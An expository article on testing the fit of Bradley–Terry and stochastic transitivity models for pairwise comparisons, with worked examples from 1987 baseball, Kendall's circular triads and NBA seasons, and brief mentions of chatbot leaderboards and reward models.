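# Goodness-of-fit tests for Bradley–Terry and stochastic transitivity models of pairwise comparisons

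## What pairwise comparison models assume and what a test of fit asks

A pairwise comparison records which of two items came out ahead, such as two football teams in a match, two wines at a tasting or two chatbots judged by an anonymous voter. Statisticians use these records to rank the items and often to score them. This requires a model, which is an assumption about how the win probabilities of different pairs are related. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a single score and derives each win probability from the difference between two scores. Goodness-of-fit tests check whether the data are compatible with this model or with the weaker stochastic transitivity conditions, which require a ranking of the items but no formula for the win probabilities.

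The oldest uses are in sport. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players are closely related to it. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also surveys newer uses. On a chatbot leaderboard, the items are language models, and people vote between two answers to the same prompt. In a reward model, the items are the answers, which a network learns to score from human preferences. Developers then train a language model towards high scores. The number of comparisons per item varies widely across data sets. The survey lists about 5,300 American football games among 32 teams, 136,000 votes on 53 models in Chatbot Arena, and 160,000 comparisons among 320,000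 responses in one collection of preference data.

### Win probabilities, scores and link functions

Here n is the number of items, k is the number of comparisons per pair, and p_ij is the probability that item i beats item j in one comparison. Ignoring ties, p_ji = 1 − p_ij, so a full table of win probabilities contains n(n − 1)/2 free numbers. The entries are probabilities because results vary, as when a weaker team wins. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) starts from the observation that a person offered the same two options twice does not always make the same choice.

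No assumption so far connects one entry with another. Item 1 could beat item 2 almost always, item 2 could beat item 3 almost always, and item 3 could still beat item 1 more often than not. Models differ in how much they restrict the entries.

Bradley–Terry removes most of it. Each item i has a score s_i, and

p_ij = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

Dividing p_ij by p_ji gives the odds that i beats j, and the logarithm of these odds is s_i − s_j. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so only n − 1 of the scores are free. For the 53 models in the Chatbot Arena data, 1,378 win probabilities must be fitted with 52 free scores.

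The link function F turns a score difference into a probability through p_ij = F(s_i − s_j). It rises with the difference and satisfies F(−t) = 1 − F(t), so the two items' chances add up to one. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), while Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses the cumulative normal curve. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, explain that such curves arise when each item's performance in a comparison is its score plus random noise, and the better performance wins. Normal noise leads to Thurstone's curve, and noise with a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that arises in the study of extreme values) leads to the logistic one. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

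### The cycle condition

Nobody observes the scores, so a test needs a consequence of the model that involves win probabilities alone. Take three items and go round them, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds along the way are s_1 − s_2, s_2 − s_3 and s_3 − s_1. Every score enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and therefore

log(p_12/p_21) + log(p_23/p_32) + log(p_31/p_13) = 0.

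The same cancellation happens on a closed loop of any length, and this is called the cycle condition. For three items, taking exponentials and multiplying out gives the equivalent form p_12 p_23 p_31 = p_13 p_32 p_21. If each of the three pairs plays once, the results can form a cycle in two ways, which are equally likely under Bradley–Terry.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two win probabilities therefore determine the third. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) builds its extension of the model on this point. Suppose p_12 = 0.6 and p_23 = 0.7. The odds are 1.5 and 2.333, and their product, 3.5, is the odds that item 1 beats item 3, so p_13 must be 3.5/4.5 = 0.778. Hamilton and colleagues recount an argument by Jech that helps explain this number. Suppose items 1 and 3 never meet, but each plays item 2 once. Item 1 wins the indirect comparison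 if it beats item 2 and item 2 beats item 3, which has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Item 3 wins if both results are reversed, which has probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Other outcomes don't count. The odds for item 1 are then 0.42/0.12, which is again 3.5.

The converse also holds. Georgakopoulos and Tyros (2016), in *The Bradley-Terry condition is $L_1$-testable*, prove that a complete table with no zeros or ones comes from Bradley–Terry scores exactly when every triangle of items satisfies the product form. Checking only the triangles through one chosen item r is enough. If they satisfy the product form, then giving r the strength 1 and every other item a strength equal to its odds against r reproduces the whole table. The number of such triangles is (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, which equals the number of free probabilities minus the number of free scores. The model therefore imposes one restriction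 on a table of three items and 1,326 on a table of 53.

Real data rarely cover every pair. In the comparison graph, each item is a point and an edge joins each pair that was compared. Data can contradict the Bradley–Terry model only if this graph has a closed loop. A knockout tournament has none, so one can start from any player and assign scores match by match to reproduce any set of win probabilities. Its results therefore cannot contradict the model. This changes if i's chance of beating j can depend on who hosts the match, as Makur and Singh (2024) allow in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*. Bradley–Terry then also implies that the venue makes no difference, which data can contradict even without a loop.

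The Bradley–Terry model can fail badly, as in Georgakopoulos and Tyros's example of three items in a circle, each beating the next with probability 0.9. Each log-odds is about 2.2, so they sum to 6.6 around the loop, but the model requires a sum of zero. If we fit Bradley–Terry scores to a large balanced sample drawn from these probabilities, the three scores come out nearly equal, because every item wins about half of its games. The fitted probabilities are then all close to 0.5, as they would be for three perfectly matched items.

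This holds beyond the example because, for a given schedule of comparisons, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total number of wins. Reversing one win of 1 over 2, one of 2 over 3 and one of 3 over 1 leaves every total unchanged, so the scores stay the same. Bradley–Terry scores, however precise, therefore cannot show how well the model fits, and a test has to use the results for each pair.

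### Strong, moderate and weak transitivity

Anyone who wants a ranking and not a probability forecast may be content with less than Bradley–Terry. Three weaker conditions have a long history in psychology and economics. Each concerns triples of items in which i is at least an even bet against j and j is at least an even bet against k, that is, p_ij ≥ 1/2 and p_jk ≥ 1/2. They differ in what they then require of p_ik:

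- Strong stochastic transitivity (SST): p_ik is at least the larger of p_ij and p_jk.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST): p_ik is at least the smaller of p_ij and p_jk.
- Weak stochastic transitivity (WST): p_ik is at least 1/2.

The larger of the two probabilities is at least the smaller, and both are at least 1/2, so every table that satisfies SST satisfies MST, and every table that satisfies MST satisfies WST. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models satisfy SST because their link functions are increasing, whatever their exact shape. If i is at least an even bet against j, and j against k, then s_i ≥ s_j ≥ s_k. The difference s_i − s_k is therefore at least as large as both s_i − s_j and s_j − s_k, so under an increasing link function, i's probability of beating k is at least as large as i's probability of beating j and j's probability of beating k.

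WST holds exactly when the items can be ranked, possibly with ties, so that no item is an underdog against any item below it. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that WST is the weakest of the three conditions that guarantee an overall ordering. It does not limit how the probabilities vary above 1/2. In an example from *The Network HHD* (2020), A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 51% of the time. A ranking exists, but given the first two probabilities, Bradley–Terry would put A's chance against C at 99.99%.

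Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, define SST more intuitively, by a single ranking in which a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. This definition differs from the triple version only when a pair is exactly even. If p_12 = 0.5, p_13 = 0.6 and p_23 = 0.9, the ranking 2, 1, 3 satisfies the ranking definition, but the triple version fails because it requires p_13 to be at least 0.9.

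MST looks like a mere halfway house, but it has a model of its own. He and Natenzon (2023) study choices in which the win probability depends on a ratio: the difference in value between two options, divided by how different the options are in kind. Two similar products are easy to compare, so a small advantage decides the choice; with dissimilar ones the same advantage gets lost. Call the values u and the dissimilarities d, and let d obey the triangle inequality, as distances do. If i is better than j and j better than k, then

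(u_i − u_k)/d_ik ≥ [(u_i − u_j) + (u_j − u_k)]/(d_ij + d_jk),

and the right-hand side lies between the two separate ratios. The ratio for i against k can therefore fall below the larger of them but never below the smaller, which is moderate transitivity. He and Natenzon show that this is also the only testable implication of such models. (Their version is slightly stricter. In the form that *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives, p_ik must exceed the smaller probability unless all three are equal.)

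In the example with p_12 = 0.6 and p_23 = 0.7, varying p_13 distinguishes all the classes. The table below lists values of p_13 with the sum of log-odds around the loop, which must be zero under Bradley–Terry.

| p_13 | Sum of log-odds | Bradley–Terry | SST | MST | WST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −1.69 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.778 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.72 | 0.31 | no | yes | yes | yes |
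| 0.65 | 0.63 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0.55 | 1.05 | no | no | no | yes |
| 0.45 | 1.45 | no | no | no | no |

In the last row, item 3 is more likely than not to beat item 1, so the three items form a cycle and no ranking fits. The first row shows that p_13 can be too high for Bradley–Terry as well as too low. Strong, moderate and weak transitivity only require p_13 to be at least 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 respectively, whereas Bradley–Terry requires one exact value.

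Thurstone's normal curve also gives a single value for p_13, 0.782. Even if p_12 and p_23 were known exactly, it would take more than 10,000 comparisons of items 1 and 3 to reduce the standard error of p_13 to the difference between 0.782 and 0.778. Three items are therefore of little use for deciding which of the two curves is right. They are even less useful for deciding whether any curve is right, because a link function chosen for the purpose can reproduce the row with 0.72, or any other row that satisfies SST.

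With four items, a table can satisfy SST even though no link function reproduces it. Shah and colleagues construct one with p_12 = 0.75, p_34 = 0.625, p_13 = 0.875 and p_24 = 1. If the table came from scores and a rising curve, the first two entries would imply s_1 − s_2 > s_3 − s_4. Adding s_2 − s_3 to both sides gives s_1 − s_3 > s_2 − s_4, so p_13 would have to be at least as large as p_24, but it is smaller. They illustrate such a table with car buyers who choose the more economical car when the difference in fuel consumption is large and otherwise choose by comfort. Although one ranking of the cars covers both qualities, no single score per car can represent them both. Bradley–Terry may therefore be rejected because its curve is wrong or because no one-score model fits, and these two problems need different remedies.

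### Hypotheses, errors and power

An analyst cannot observe the true win probabilities, only k results for each pair, which most tests treat as independent draws with a fixed probability p_ij. Even if Bradley–Terry holds exactly, the observed win rates will deviate from the cycle condition. A test of fit checks whether the deviation is larger than chance would explain.

A test of fit starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that analysts assume until the data contradict it. The null is usually that the table belongs to the class in question, for instance that some set of scores generates it. The alternative hypothesis is that the table lies outside the class. Rejecting a true null is a type I error, and analysts commonly cap its probability at 5%. Failing to reject a false null is a type II error. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null, or one minus the probability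 of a type II error. Power depends on which table outside the class is the true one.

A simple test for three items sums the observed log-odds around the loop and rejects Bradley–Terry if the sum is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The variance of the sum is roughly the total of 1/(k p(1 − p)) over the three pairs. If the true probabilities are those in the row with p_13 = 0.65, which violates both SST and Bradley–Terry, the usual normal approximation gives the test a power of 12% with k = 20 comparisons per pair, 41% with 100, and 93% with 400. If p_13 is 0.72 instead, the power is only 38% with 400 comparisons per pair.

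A test's power therefore makes sense only alongside a statement of how wrong the model is. The separation distance measures this as the distance from the true table to the nearest table in the tested class. For score models, Makur and Singh sum the squared differences between the two tables over all ordered pairs, take the square root and divide by n. For the row with 0.65, the nearest Bradley–Terry table has p_12 ≈ 0.556, p_23 ≈ 0.652 and p_13 ≈ 0.702, and the distance is about 0.039. This is much smaller than the shortfall of 0.128 between 0.65 and the predicted 0.778 because the best fit spreads the error over all three pairs.

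Other measures would rank the failures differently. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* measures departures from Bradley–Terry in log-odds, because a shift of 0.099 matters little at a probability of 0.5 but turns 0.9 into 0.999, and odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 999 to 1. A distance in probabilities counts the two shifts equally. Georgakopoulos and Tyros use the average absolute change per pair needed to turn the table into a Bradley–Terry one. They assume that any p_ij can be looked up exactly, which removes noise from the problem. If the average change needed is at least 0.05, checking 22 triangles picked at random exposes the failure with probability at least 2/3, no matter how many items there are. Most of the difficulty of real tests comes from having to estimate the probabilities.

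A test's total error at distance ε is its highest type I error probability over all tables in the class plus its highest type II error probability over all tables at distance ε or more. A test that ignores the data and tosses a coin has a total error of 1. Makur and Singh define the critical threshold as the smallest ε at which some test brings the total down to 1/2, a figure they chose by convention. Below this threshold, every test does badly on some table. Because this is a worst-case result, a particular table nearer than the threshold may still be easy to tell from a Bradley–Terry one.

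### Reading a rejection and a non-rejection

A rejection is evidence against the null hypothesis as a whole, which includes the assumptions that results are independent and that each p_ij is constant. These assumptions can fail because teams improve over a season and voters differ from one another. In a construction by Shah and colleagues, 40% of a population rank three items 1, 2, 3, another 40% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 20% rank them 3, 1, 2. In the pooled votes, item 1 beats item 2 with probability 0.6, item 2 beats item 3 with probability 0.8, and item 3 beats item 1 with probability 0.6. The pooled table violates even WST, although every voter has a consistent ranking.

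A non-rejection is harder to interpret, most obviously because the test may have low power. With 20 comparisons per pair, the loop test fails to reject Bradley–Terry for the row with 0.65 in 88 cases out of 100. Makur and Singh also point out that no test can determine whether an unobserved pair follows Bradley–Terry, since any win probability for that pair is compatible with the same data. A model that passes on the observed pairs may therefore predict the missing ones badly, and people often fit the model to make those predictions.

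More data raises a test's power against a fixed alternative, but a non-rejection still doesn't prove that the model holds. With three items, the possible tables fill a cube with axes p_12, p_23 and p_13, and the Bradley–Terry tables form a curved surface inside it. Every point on the surface has tables arbitrarily close to it that violate the model slightly and generate almost the same data. Suppose we took "not Bradley–Terry" as the null hypothesis and capped the type I error at 5%. The probability of rejection could not exceed 5% on the surface either, because it changes continuously with the table, so the test would have no useful power. Data can, however, support the claim that the table lies within a stated distance of the model.

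For WST, the null and alternative hypotheses can be swapped. In the same cube, each of the three pairs can lean either way, which makes eight regions. Two contain the cycles, and the other six each correspond to one ranking. The tables with a ranking fill solid regions, so small changes to the probabilities in most of them still leave a ranking. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore uses the failure of WST as the null hypothesis. Failing to reject WST in the usual test shows only that there is insufficient evidence against it, whereas a rejection in Toyoda's test is positive evidence that a ranking exists. Getting such evidence takes many comparisons near the border with a cyclic region. The row with p_13 = 0.55 is only 0.05 away from a cycle, and confirming its ranking with reasonable power would take several hundred comparisons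 of items 1 and 3.

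## Residual tests on baseball and basketball results

The classical test of the Bradley–Terry model compares the number of times each item beat each of the others with the number expected from the fitted scores. The fitted scores always reproduce each item's total wins, so the test can only find evidence against the model in how those wins are distributed among the item's opponents.

### Pearson's chi-squared and the likelihood ratio

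Suppose items i and j meet k times and i wins w_ij of the comparisons. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the scores under which the observed results are most probable. These scores give a fitted win probability q_ij, so the model expects k q_ij wins for i. Pearson's chi-squared statistic divides each squared discrepancy by the variance of w_ij under the model and adds up the results over all pairs:

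X² = Σ (w_ij − k q_ij)² / [k q_ij (1 − q_ij)].

The likelihood-ratio statistic, which statistical software reports as the residual deviance, measures how much more probable the results become if each pair has a win probability of its own, equal to the observed share of wins:

G² = 2 Σ [w_ij log(w_ij / (k q_ij)) + w_ji log(w_ji / (k q_ji))].

Both statistics are zero if the fit is perfect, and they are usually close to each other when there are many comparisons per pair. To judge whether a value is too large, analysts compare it with a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squares of independent standard normal variables. The number of variables in the sum is the distribution's degrees of freedom.

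A complete table has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and as many discrepancies, but these cannot vary independently. Because the fit reproduces the totals, the discrepancies of each item add up to zero. This makes n constraints, and one of them follows from the others because every win for one item is a loss for another. The degrees of freedom are therefore

n(n − 1)/2 − (n − 1) = (n − 1)(n − 2)/2,

which is also the number of independent loop restrictions that the model imposes. If some pairs never met but the comparison graph is connected, the number of compared pairs replaces n(n − 1)/2.

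### Seven baseball teams

The standard worked example, from Alan Agresti's textbook *Categorical Data Analysis*, covers the 1987 season of seven baseball teams in the Eastern Division of the American League. Games cannot end in a draw (R Documentation, *Data (paired comparisons): Baseball Games*). Each of the 21 pairs of teams met 13 times. The Bradley–Terry model has six free scores, which leaves 15 degrees of freedom. Firth (2005), in *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, sets Baltimore's score at 0 and obtains 0.68 for Cleveland, 1.11 for Boston, 1.25 for New York, 1.29 for Toronto, 1.44 for Detroit and 1.58 for Milwaukee. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 15.737.

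The web page *Paired preference models* (2008) shows the full table of wins beside the fitted counts, so anyone can check this figure by hand. For example, Detroit's score exceeds Boston's by 0.329, which gives Detroit a win probability of 0.581 and 7.56 expected wins out of 13. Detroit won 11. The squared discrepancy is 11.84 and the variance is 13 × 0.581 × 0.419 = 3.16, so this pair adds 3.74 to Pearson's statistic. It adds 2[11 log(11/7.56) + 2 log(2/5.44)] = 4.25 to the likelihood-ratio statistic. The same calculation for all 21 pairs gives the following sums.

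| Pair | Result | Expected wins of first team | Part of X² | Part of G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit–Boston | 11–2 | 7.56 | 3.74 | 4.25 |
| Baltimore–Cleveland | 7–6 | 4.36 | 2.41 | 2.25 |
| Boston–Baltimore | 12–1 | 9.77 | 2.05 | 2.59 |
| Toronto–Baltimore | 12–1 | 10.20 | 1.47 | 1.83 |
| New York–Detroit | 8–5 | 5.89 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Other 16 pairs | | | 3.56 | 3.44 |
| Total | | | 14.61 | 15.74 |

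A chi-squared variable with 15 degrees of freedom averages 15 and exceeds 25.0 5% of the time. The p-value, which is the probability of a value at least as large as the observed one, is about 0.40 for G² and 0.48 for X², so the discrepancies are about as large as chance alone would produce.

However, a season of 13 games per pair is a weak check. If the true win probabilities differed from the best Bradley–Terry fit by 12 percentage points in every pair, Pearson's test would reject the model about 80% of the time. With a difference of 6 points, which would still matter a good deal to a forecaster, it would reject about 20% of the time.

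In the most striking loop, Detroit beat Boston 11–2 over the season, Boston beat New York 7–6, and New York beat Detroit 8–5. The log-odds around this loop sum to 2.33, which is 2.1 standard errors from zero and would count as significant if someone had chosen the loop before the season. But it was picked from the 35 triangles that seven teams form, and one or two of those should be significant at the 5% level by chance.

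The value of G² also depends on how the analyst groups the games. The BradleyTerry2 manual, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), splits each pair's record by home team, which makes 42 records instead of 21. The fitted scores stay the same, but G² becomes 44.053 on 36 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.17. The extra 21 degrees of freedom test whether a pair's results depend on the venue, not whether the log-odds sum to zero around loops.

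### When the chi-squared approximation fails

The chi-squared distribution only approximates the distribution of the test statistic, and the approximation needs a reasonable number of expected wins and losses for each pair. In the baseball table, Baltimore's expected wins range from 2.2 to 4.4, which is already low. With fewer games, the approximation can fail completely.

In a league of 30 equally strong teams that play each other twice, Bradley–Terry holds exactly and there are 406 degrees of freedom, so the 5% cut-off is 454. A pair that splits its two games adds almost nothing to G², and a pair in which one team wins both adds about 4 log 2 = 2.77. Each happens half the time, so the average per pair is 1.39. After allowing for the fitted scores, G² averages about 574, with a standard deviation of about 29, so the test would reject a true model almost every season. Pearson's statistic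 has the right average here but varies too little, so it rejects too rarely. If the pairs are very lopsided, it varies too much instead.

When each pair plays only one game, G² provides no information about fit. The probability of the results under Bradley–Terry depends on the data only through each team's total wins, and the model that gives every pair its own probability predicts every result perfectly. G² is therefore the same for any two tables with the same win totals, regardless of how many cycles either contains.

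Sparse data can even prevent the fit. If one group of items won every comparison against the rest, the fitted scores of that group grow without bound. *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) cites L. R. Ford's 1957 proof that finite maximum-likelihood scores exist and are unique if arrows drawn from the winner to the loser of each comparison lead from every item to every other, directly or through intermediaries. The textbook likelihood-ratio theory assumes a fixed number of parameters, so the paper also proves new versions for hypotheses about a number of scores that grows with n.

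When each pair of teams plays more than once but only a few times, simulation is a sensible substitute for the chi-squared table. The analyst simulates many seasons from the fitted scores, refits the model to each, and checks how often the simulated statistic exceeds the observed one. This corrects the reference distribution, but the schedule still limits the test's power.

Dependence between results is harder to deal with. If the k results of a pair are positively correlated, the number of wins varies more than it would under the model (overdispersion). If any two results have correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. For 13 games, a correlation of just 0.063 multiplies it by 1.76. On 15 degrees of freedom, Pearson's statistic would then average 26.4, and the test would reject a true Bradley–Terry model about half the time.

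*Statistical Modelling of Citation Exchange Between Statistics Journals* (2013) estimated the factor of 1.76 from citations between statistics journals from 2001 to 2010, counting each citation as a win for the cited journal. These citations are clearly dependent, since one article may cite the same journal many times. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (2024) explains that quasi-likelihood handles this by adding a dispersion parameter to the model. The estimated scores stay the same, but their standard errors are multiplied by the square root of the dispersion, here √1.76 ≈ 1.33.

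This correction makes the standard errors more realistic but leaves no test of fit. The usual estimate of the dispersion is Pearson's statistic divided by its degrees of freedom, so dividing the statistic by this estimate always gives the degrees of freedom. An estimate of 1.76 could come from dependent citations, from a failure of Bradley–Terry, or from both. Separating these causes requires an independent estimate of the dispersion, for instance from the variation between years within the same pair of journals.

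A non-rejection is easier to interpret here, because positive dependence inflates the statistic. Firth fits the model to 3,727 citations among four statistics journals and gets a likelihood-ratio statistic of 4.293 on 3 degrees of freedom (p = 0.23). There are enough citations to reject a cruder model, in which a journal's score depends only on whether it is British or American, with a statistic of 1,139 on 5 degrees of freedom.

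Some analysts treat the same quantities as warnings, using fixed thresholds instead of p-values. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) does this for language models that judge other models' answers. It checks the deviance, the largest standardized residual and a residual for cycles. It also tests whether Bradley–Terry predicts comparisons left out of the fit at least as well as each pair's raw win share does. The paper notes that all such checks can miss a systematic bias, because a judge that consistently favours longer answers may still produce a perfectly consistent table.

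### Counting circular triads

An older approach needs no scores. In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting circular triads, which are sets of three items where the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Write T for their number when every pair meets once. In a triad that is not circular, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with W_i wins is in this position W_i(W_i − 1)/2 times, so

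T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ W_i(W_i − 1)/2.

R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)* reproduces an example from the 1940 paper, in which a dog chose among six foods offered two at a time. The dog chose meat and chocolate four times each, biscuit, pear and cheese twice each, and apple once. The formula gives T = 20 − 15 = 5 circular triads. The largest possible number for six items is 8, so Kendall's coefficient of consistency is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. Four of the five triads arise because the dog chose apple over meat, and reversing that choice would leave only one.

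The null hypothesis of the Kendall–Smith test is that every choice is a coin toss. Each triad is then circular with probability 1/4, so the expected number for six foods is 5, the same as the dog's count. A count well below the expected number is evidence of some consistent preference. Coin tossing is the special case of Bradley–Terry with equal scores, so rejecting it is not evidence against the general model. A high T in a single round robin is not evidence against Bradley–Terry either, because the formula shows that T depends only on the totals, and Bradley–Terry makes all tables with the same totals equally likely.

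When each pair is compared repeatedly, one can count circular triads by taking the majority winner of each pair. Two of the 35 triads in the baseball table are circular, Detroit–Toronto–New York and Detroit–Boston–New York, whereas coin tosses would produce 8.75 on average. This count treats Detroit's 11–2 record against Boston the same as a 7–6 record, so it discards most of the season's information about the win probabilities.

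### Splitting margins into scores and cycles

Many comparisons produce a number, such as the points by which a team won. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) builds a family of residual tests for such data. It models each margin of i over j as a mean m_ij plus random error with variance σ². The tests check the hypothesis that each item i has a score s_i such that m_ij = s_i − s_j for every pair. Bradley–Terry assumes the same structure for log-odds. Under the hypothesis, the mean margins around any closed loop sum to zero, as the log-odds do under Bradley–Terry.

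Every table of mean margins splits in exactly one way into a linear part, which comes from scores, and a cyclic part, which no scores can explain. Suppose item 1 beats item 2 by 2 points on average, item 2 beats item 3 by 2, and item 1 beats item 3 by only 1. In a complete table, an item's score in the linear part is the sum of its mean margins divided by n, the number of items, so the scores are 3/3 = 1, 0 and −1. The differences between these scores give margins of 1, 1 and 2. Subtracting them from the observed margins leaves the cyclic part, in which item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and item 3 beats item 1, each by 1 point.

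The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up. Here the squared margins total 9, of which the linear part accounts for 6 and the cyclic part for 3. For n items, the linear part has n − 1 dimensions and the cyclic part has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, which equals the degrees of freedom of the classical test. Three-item cycles generate the whole cyclic part, but with four or more items they overlap, so different combinations of them can produce the same cyclic part.

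Rejecting the score model does not settle whether a ranking exists, because a nonzero cyclic part does not always create a cycle. In the example, the ranking 1, 2, 3 still holds. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) varies the size of the two parts. Let the linear part be a times the margins 1 for 1 over 2, 1 for 2 over 3, and 2 for 1 over 3. Let the cyclic part be b times a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1 by one point each. The score model holds only if b = 0. The analogue of strong stochastic transitivity holds while b is less than a/2, and the ranking holds until b exceeds 2a.

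### The residual statistic

The basic test of Singh and Davidov (2026) fits the scores by least squares and adds up squared residuals, weighted by the number k_ij of comparisons in each pair:

R = Σ k_ij [ȳ_ij − (ŝ_i − ŝ_j)]²,

where ȳ_ij is the average observed margin and ŝ_i a fitted score. If the score model holds and the errors are normal, R has the same distribution as

λ_1 Z_1² + λ_2 Z_2² + … + λ_r Z_r²,

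where the Z's are independent standard normal variables and r is the number of compared pairs minus (n − 1). The weights λ are the nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the weighted residuals. In other words, they are the variances of the residuals along their r independent directions. A lemma in the paper's appendix implies that for this basic statistic every weight equals σ². R/σ² then follows an ordinary chi-squared distribution with r degrees of freedom, whatever the scores are. The error variance itself can come from repeated meetings of the same pair.

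If the score model is false, each Z gains a constant shift. For a complete, balanced schedule, R/σ² then grows on average by the sum of k_ij times the squared cyclic margins, divided by σ², which makes power easy to predict. In one of Singh and Davidov's simulations, 30 items meet ten times per pair, and the cyclic part consists of two triads that share a pair. If the error variance is 1, the average increase is 80 on top of 406 degrees of freedom, which implies a power of about 83%. The simulated power is 81.8%.

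On the same data, the Kendall–Smith count has a power of 7.8%, barely above the 5% it would have if it ignored the data. A plausible reason is that 30 items form 4,060 triads. If the items are otherwise equal, about 1,000 of these are circular by chance, with a standard deviation of about 28, so two real cycles are hard to detect. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the count uses only who won more often. Singh and Davidov also try a version that counts triads whose average margins sum to more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Its power is 49.6%, so using the margins helps a great deal, and pooling all the residuals helps further.

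An analyst who knew which triads might be cyclic could do even better with a regression test aimed at those triads. With three weaker cycles, R has a power of 36.6%, while a regression test for those three triads has a power of 70.9%. But the regression test can have much less power than R if it targets the wrong triads. In a setting with stronger cycles, where R rejects 99.6% of the time, a regression test for ten other triads rejects only 34.8% of the time.

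### Why a graph without loops reveals nothing

Testing is impossible when r = 0. This happens when the comparison graph is a tree, meaning it is connected and has no loops, as in a knockout tournament. A tree on n items has exactly n − 1 edges, so we can assign scores edge by edge to match every observed average margin exactly. Every residual is then zero whatever the results were, and so is R.

For win/loss data, X² and G² are likewise zero, with zero degrees of freedom, however many games each pair plays. Loops elsewhere in the graph don't help to test a link that lies outside them. If two leagues of ten teams are linked only by games between their champions, the scores can always reproduce the result of that link, so no test can check it, even though every predicted result between teams of different leagues relies on it.

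A loop of more than three compared pairs can reveal a departure, although Singh and Davidov state that all three pairs of an inconsistent triad must have been compared. If the only pairs are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, with k games each, the four edges and three free scores leave one degree of freedom. R then equals k/4 times the squared sum of the average margins around the square, and it grows with k if the true sum is not zero. This matters when the teams in each of two groups play only teams from the other, because such schedules have loops of four but no triangles.

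### Unbalanced and sparse schedules

In many data sets, a few pairs meet often and most hardly ever meet. Moderate imbalance does little harm. When the number of games varies randomly around ten per pair, power in the case of three weaker cycles stays between 35.8% and 37.7%. Severe imbalance does more harm because the rarely compared pairs add noise to R but little information.

For this case Singh and Davidov fit the scores to all the data but sum the residuals only over frequently compared pairs. One version includes pairs whose number of comparisons keeps growing as data accumulate, and the other includes only pairs whose share of all comparisons does not shrink to zero. The weights λ generally differ, so they simulate the weighted sum to get the critical value. In their example, 30 items form a chain with 20 comparisons per link, two further pairs have 20 and 10 comparisons, and all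 others have between zero and five. With one weak cycle among the frequently compared pairs, R has a power of 10.7%. The restricted versions, which keep pairs with at least 10 or at least 20 comparisons, reach 67.8% and 68.9%, but they would miss a cycle among the rarely compared pairs.

For large n, the paper replaces the sum with the average squared residual, which is approximately normal even when k stays small. Under the score model this average is close to σ²/k. A cyclic part raises it, but a few cycles among very many items raise it too little to detect.

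If no pair meets more than once, the analyst cannot estimate σ² from repeated meetings, so large residuals could mean either noisy results or a bad model. To get round this, Singh and Davidov assume that the analyst can name a small set of suspect items in advance. They estimate the noise level from the remaining items and test whether the average squared residual is higher among the suspects. The test works on random schedules that cover only a small fraction of the pairs, as long as the suspects remain connected and form many triangles.

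In simulations with six suspects among 30 to 200 items, the test has less power when fewer pairs meet. Its power is 42% to 55% if each pair meets with probability 1/2, and 31% to 43% if the probability is 1/3. The type I error rate is about 7% for 30 items and close to the intended 5% from about 70 items onwards. The simulated departures are large, since four cycles share one pair and together shift its mean margin by four points. Much of the power probably depends on whether that pair happened to meet. Identifying the suspects is a bigger obstacle in practice. Singh and Davidov say that doing so from the data may be as hard as detecting the misfit.

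### Basketball and football seasons

Singh and Davidov apply the basic statistic to nine seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA), from 2015–16 to 2024–25 without the season that the pandemic disrupted. Each has 30 teams and a moderately unbalanced schedule. Using 100,000 simulated values of the null distribution, they obtain these p-values:

| Season | p-value |
|---|---|
| 2015–16 | below 0.00001 |
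| 2016–17 | 0.00017 |
| 2017–18 | below 0.00001 |
| 2018–19 | 0.00008 |
| 2020–21 | below 0.00001 |
| 2021–22 | below 0.00001 |
| 2022–23 | 0.00001 |
| 2023–24 | 0.04466 |
| 2024–25 | below 0.00001 |

The test rejects the score model, which assumes one fixed score per team and independent errors of equal variance, at the 5% level in all nine NBA seasons, and by a wide margin in eight. Only the 2023–24 rejection would not survive a correction for running nine tests.

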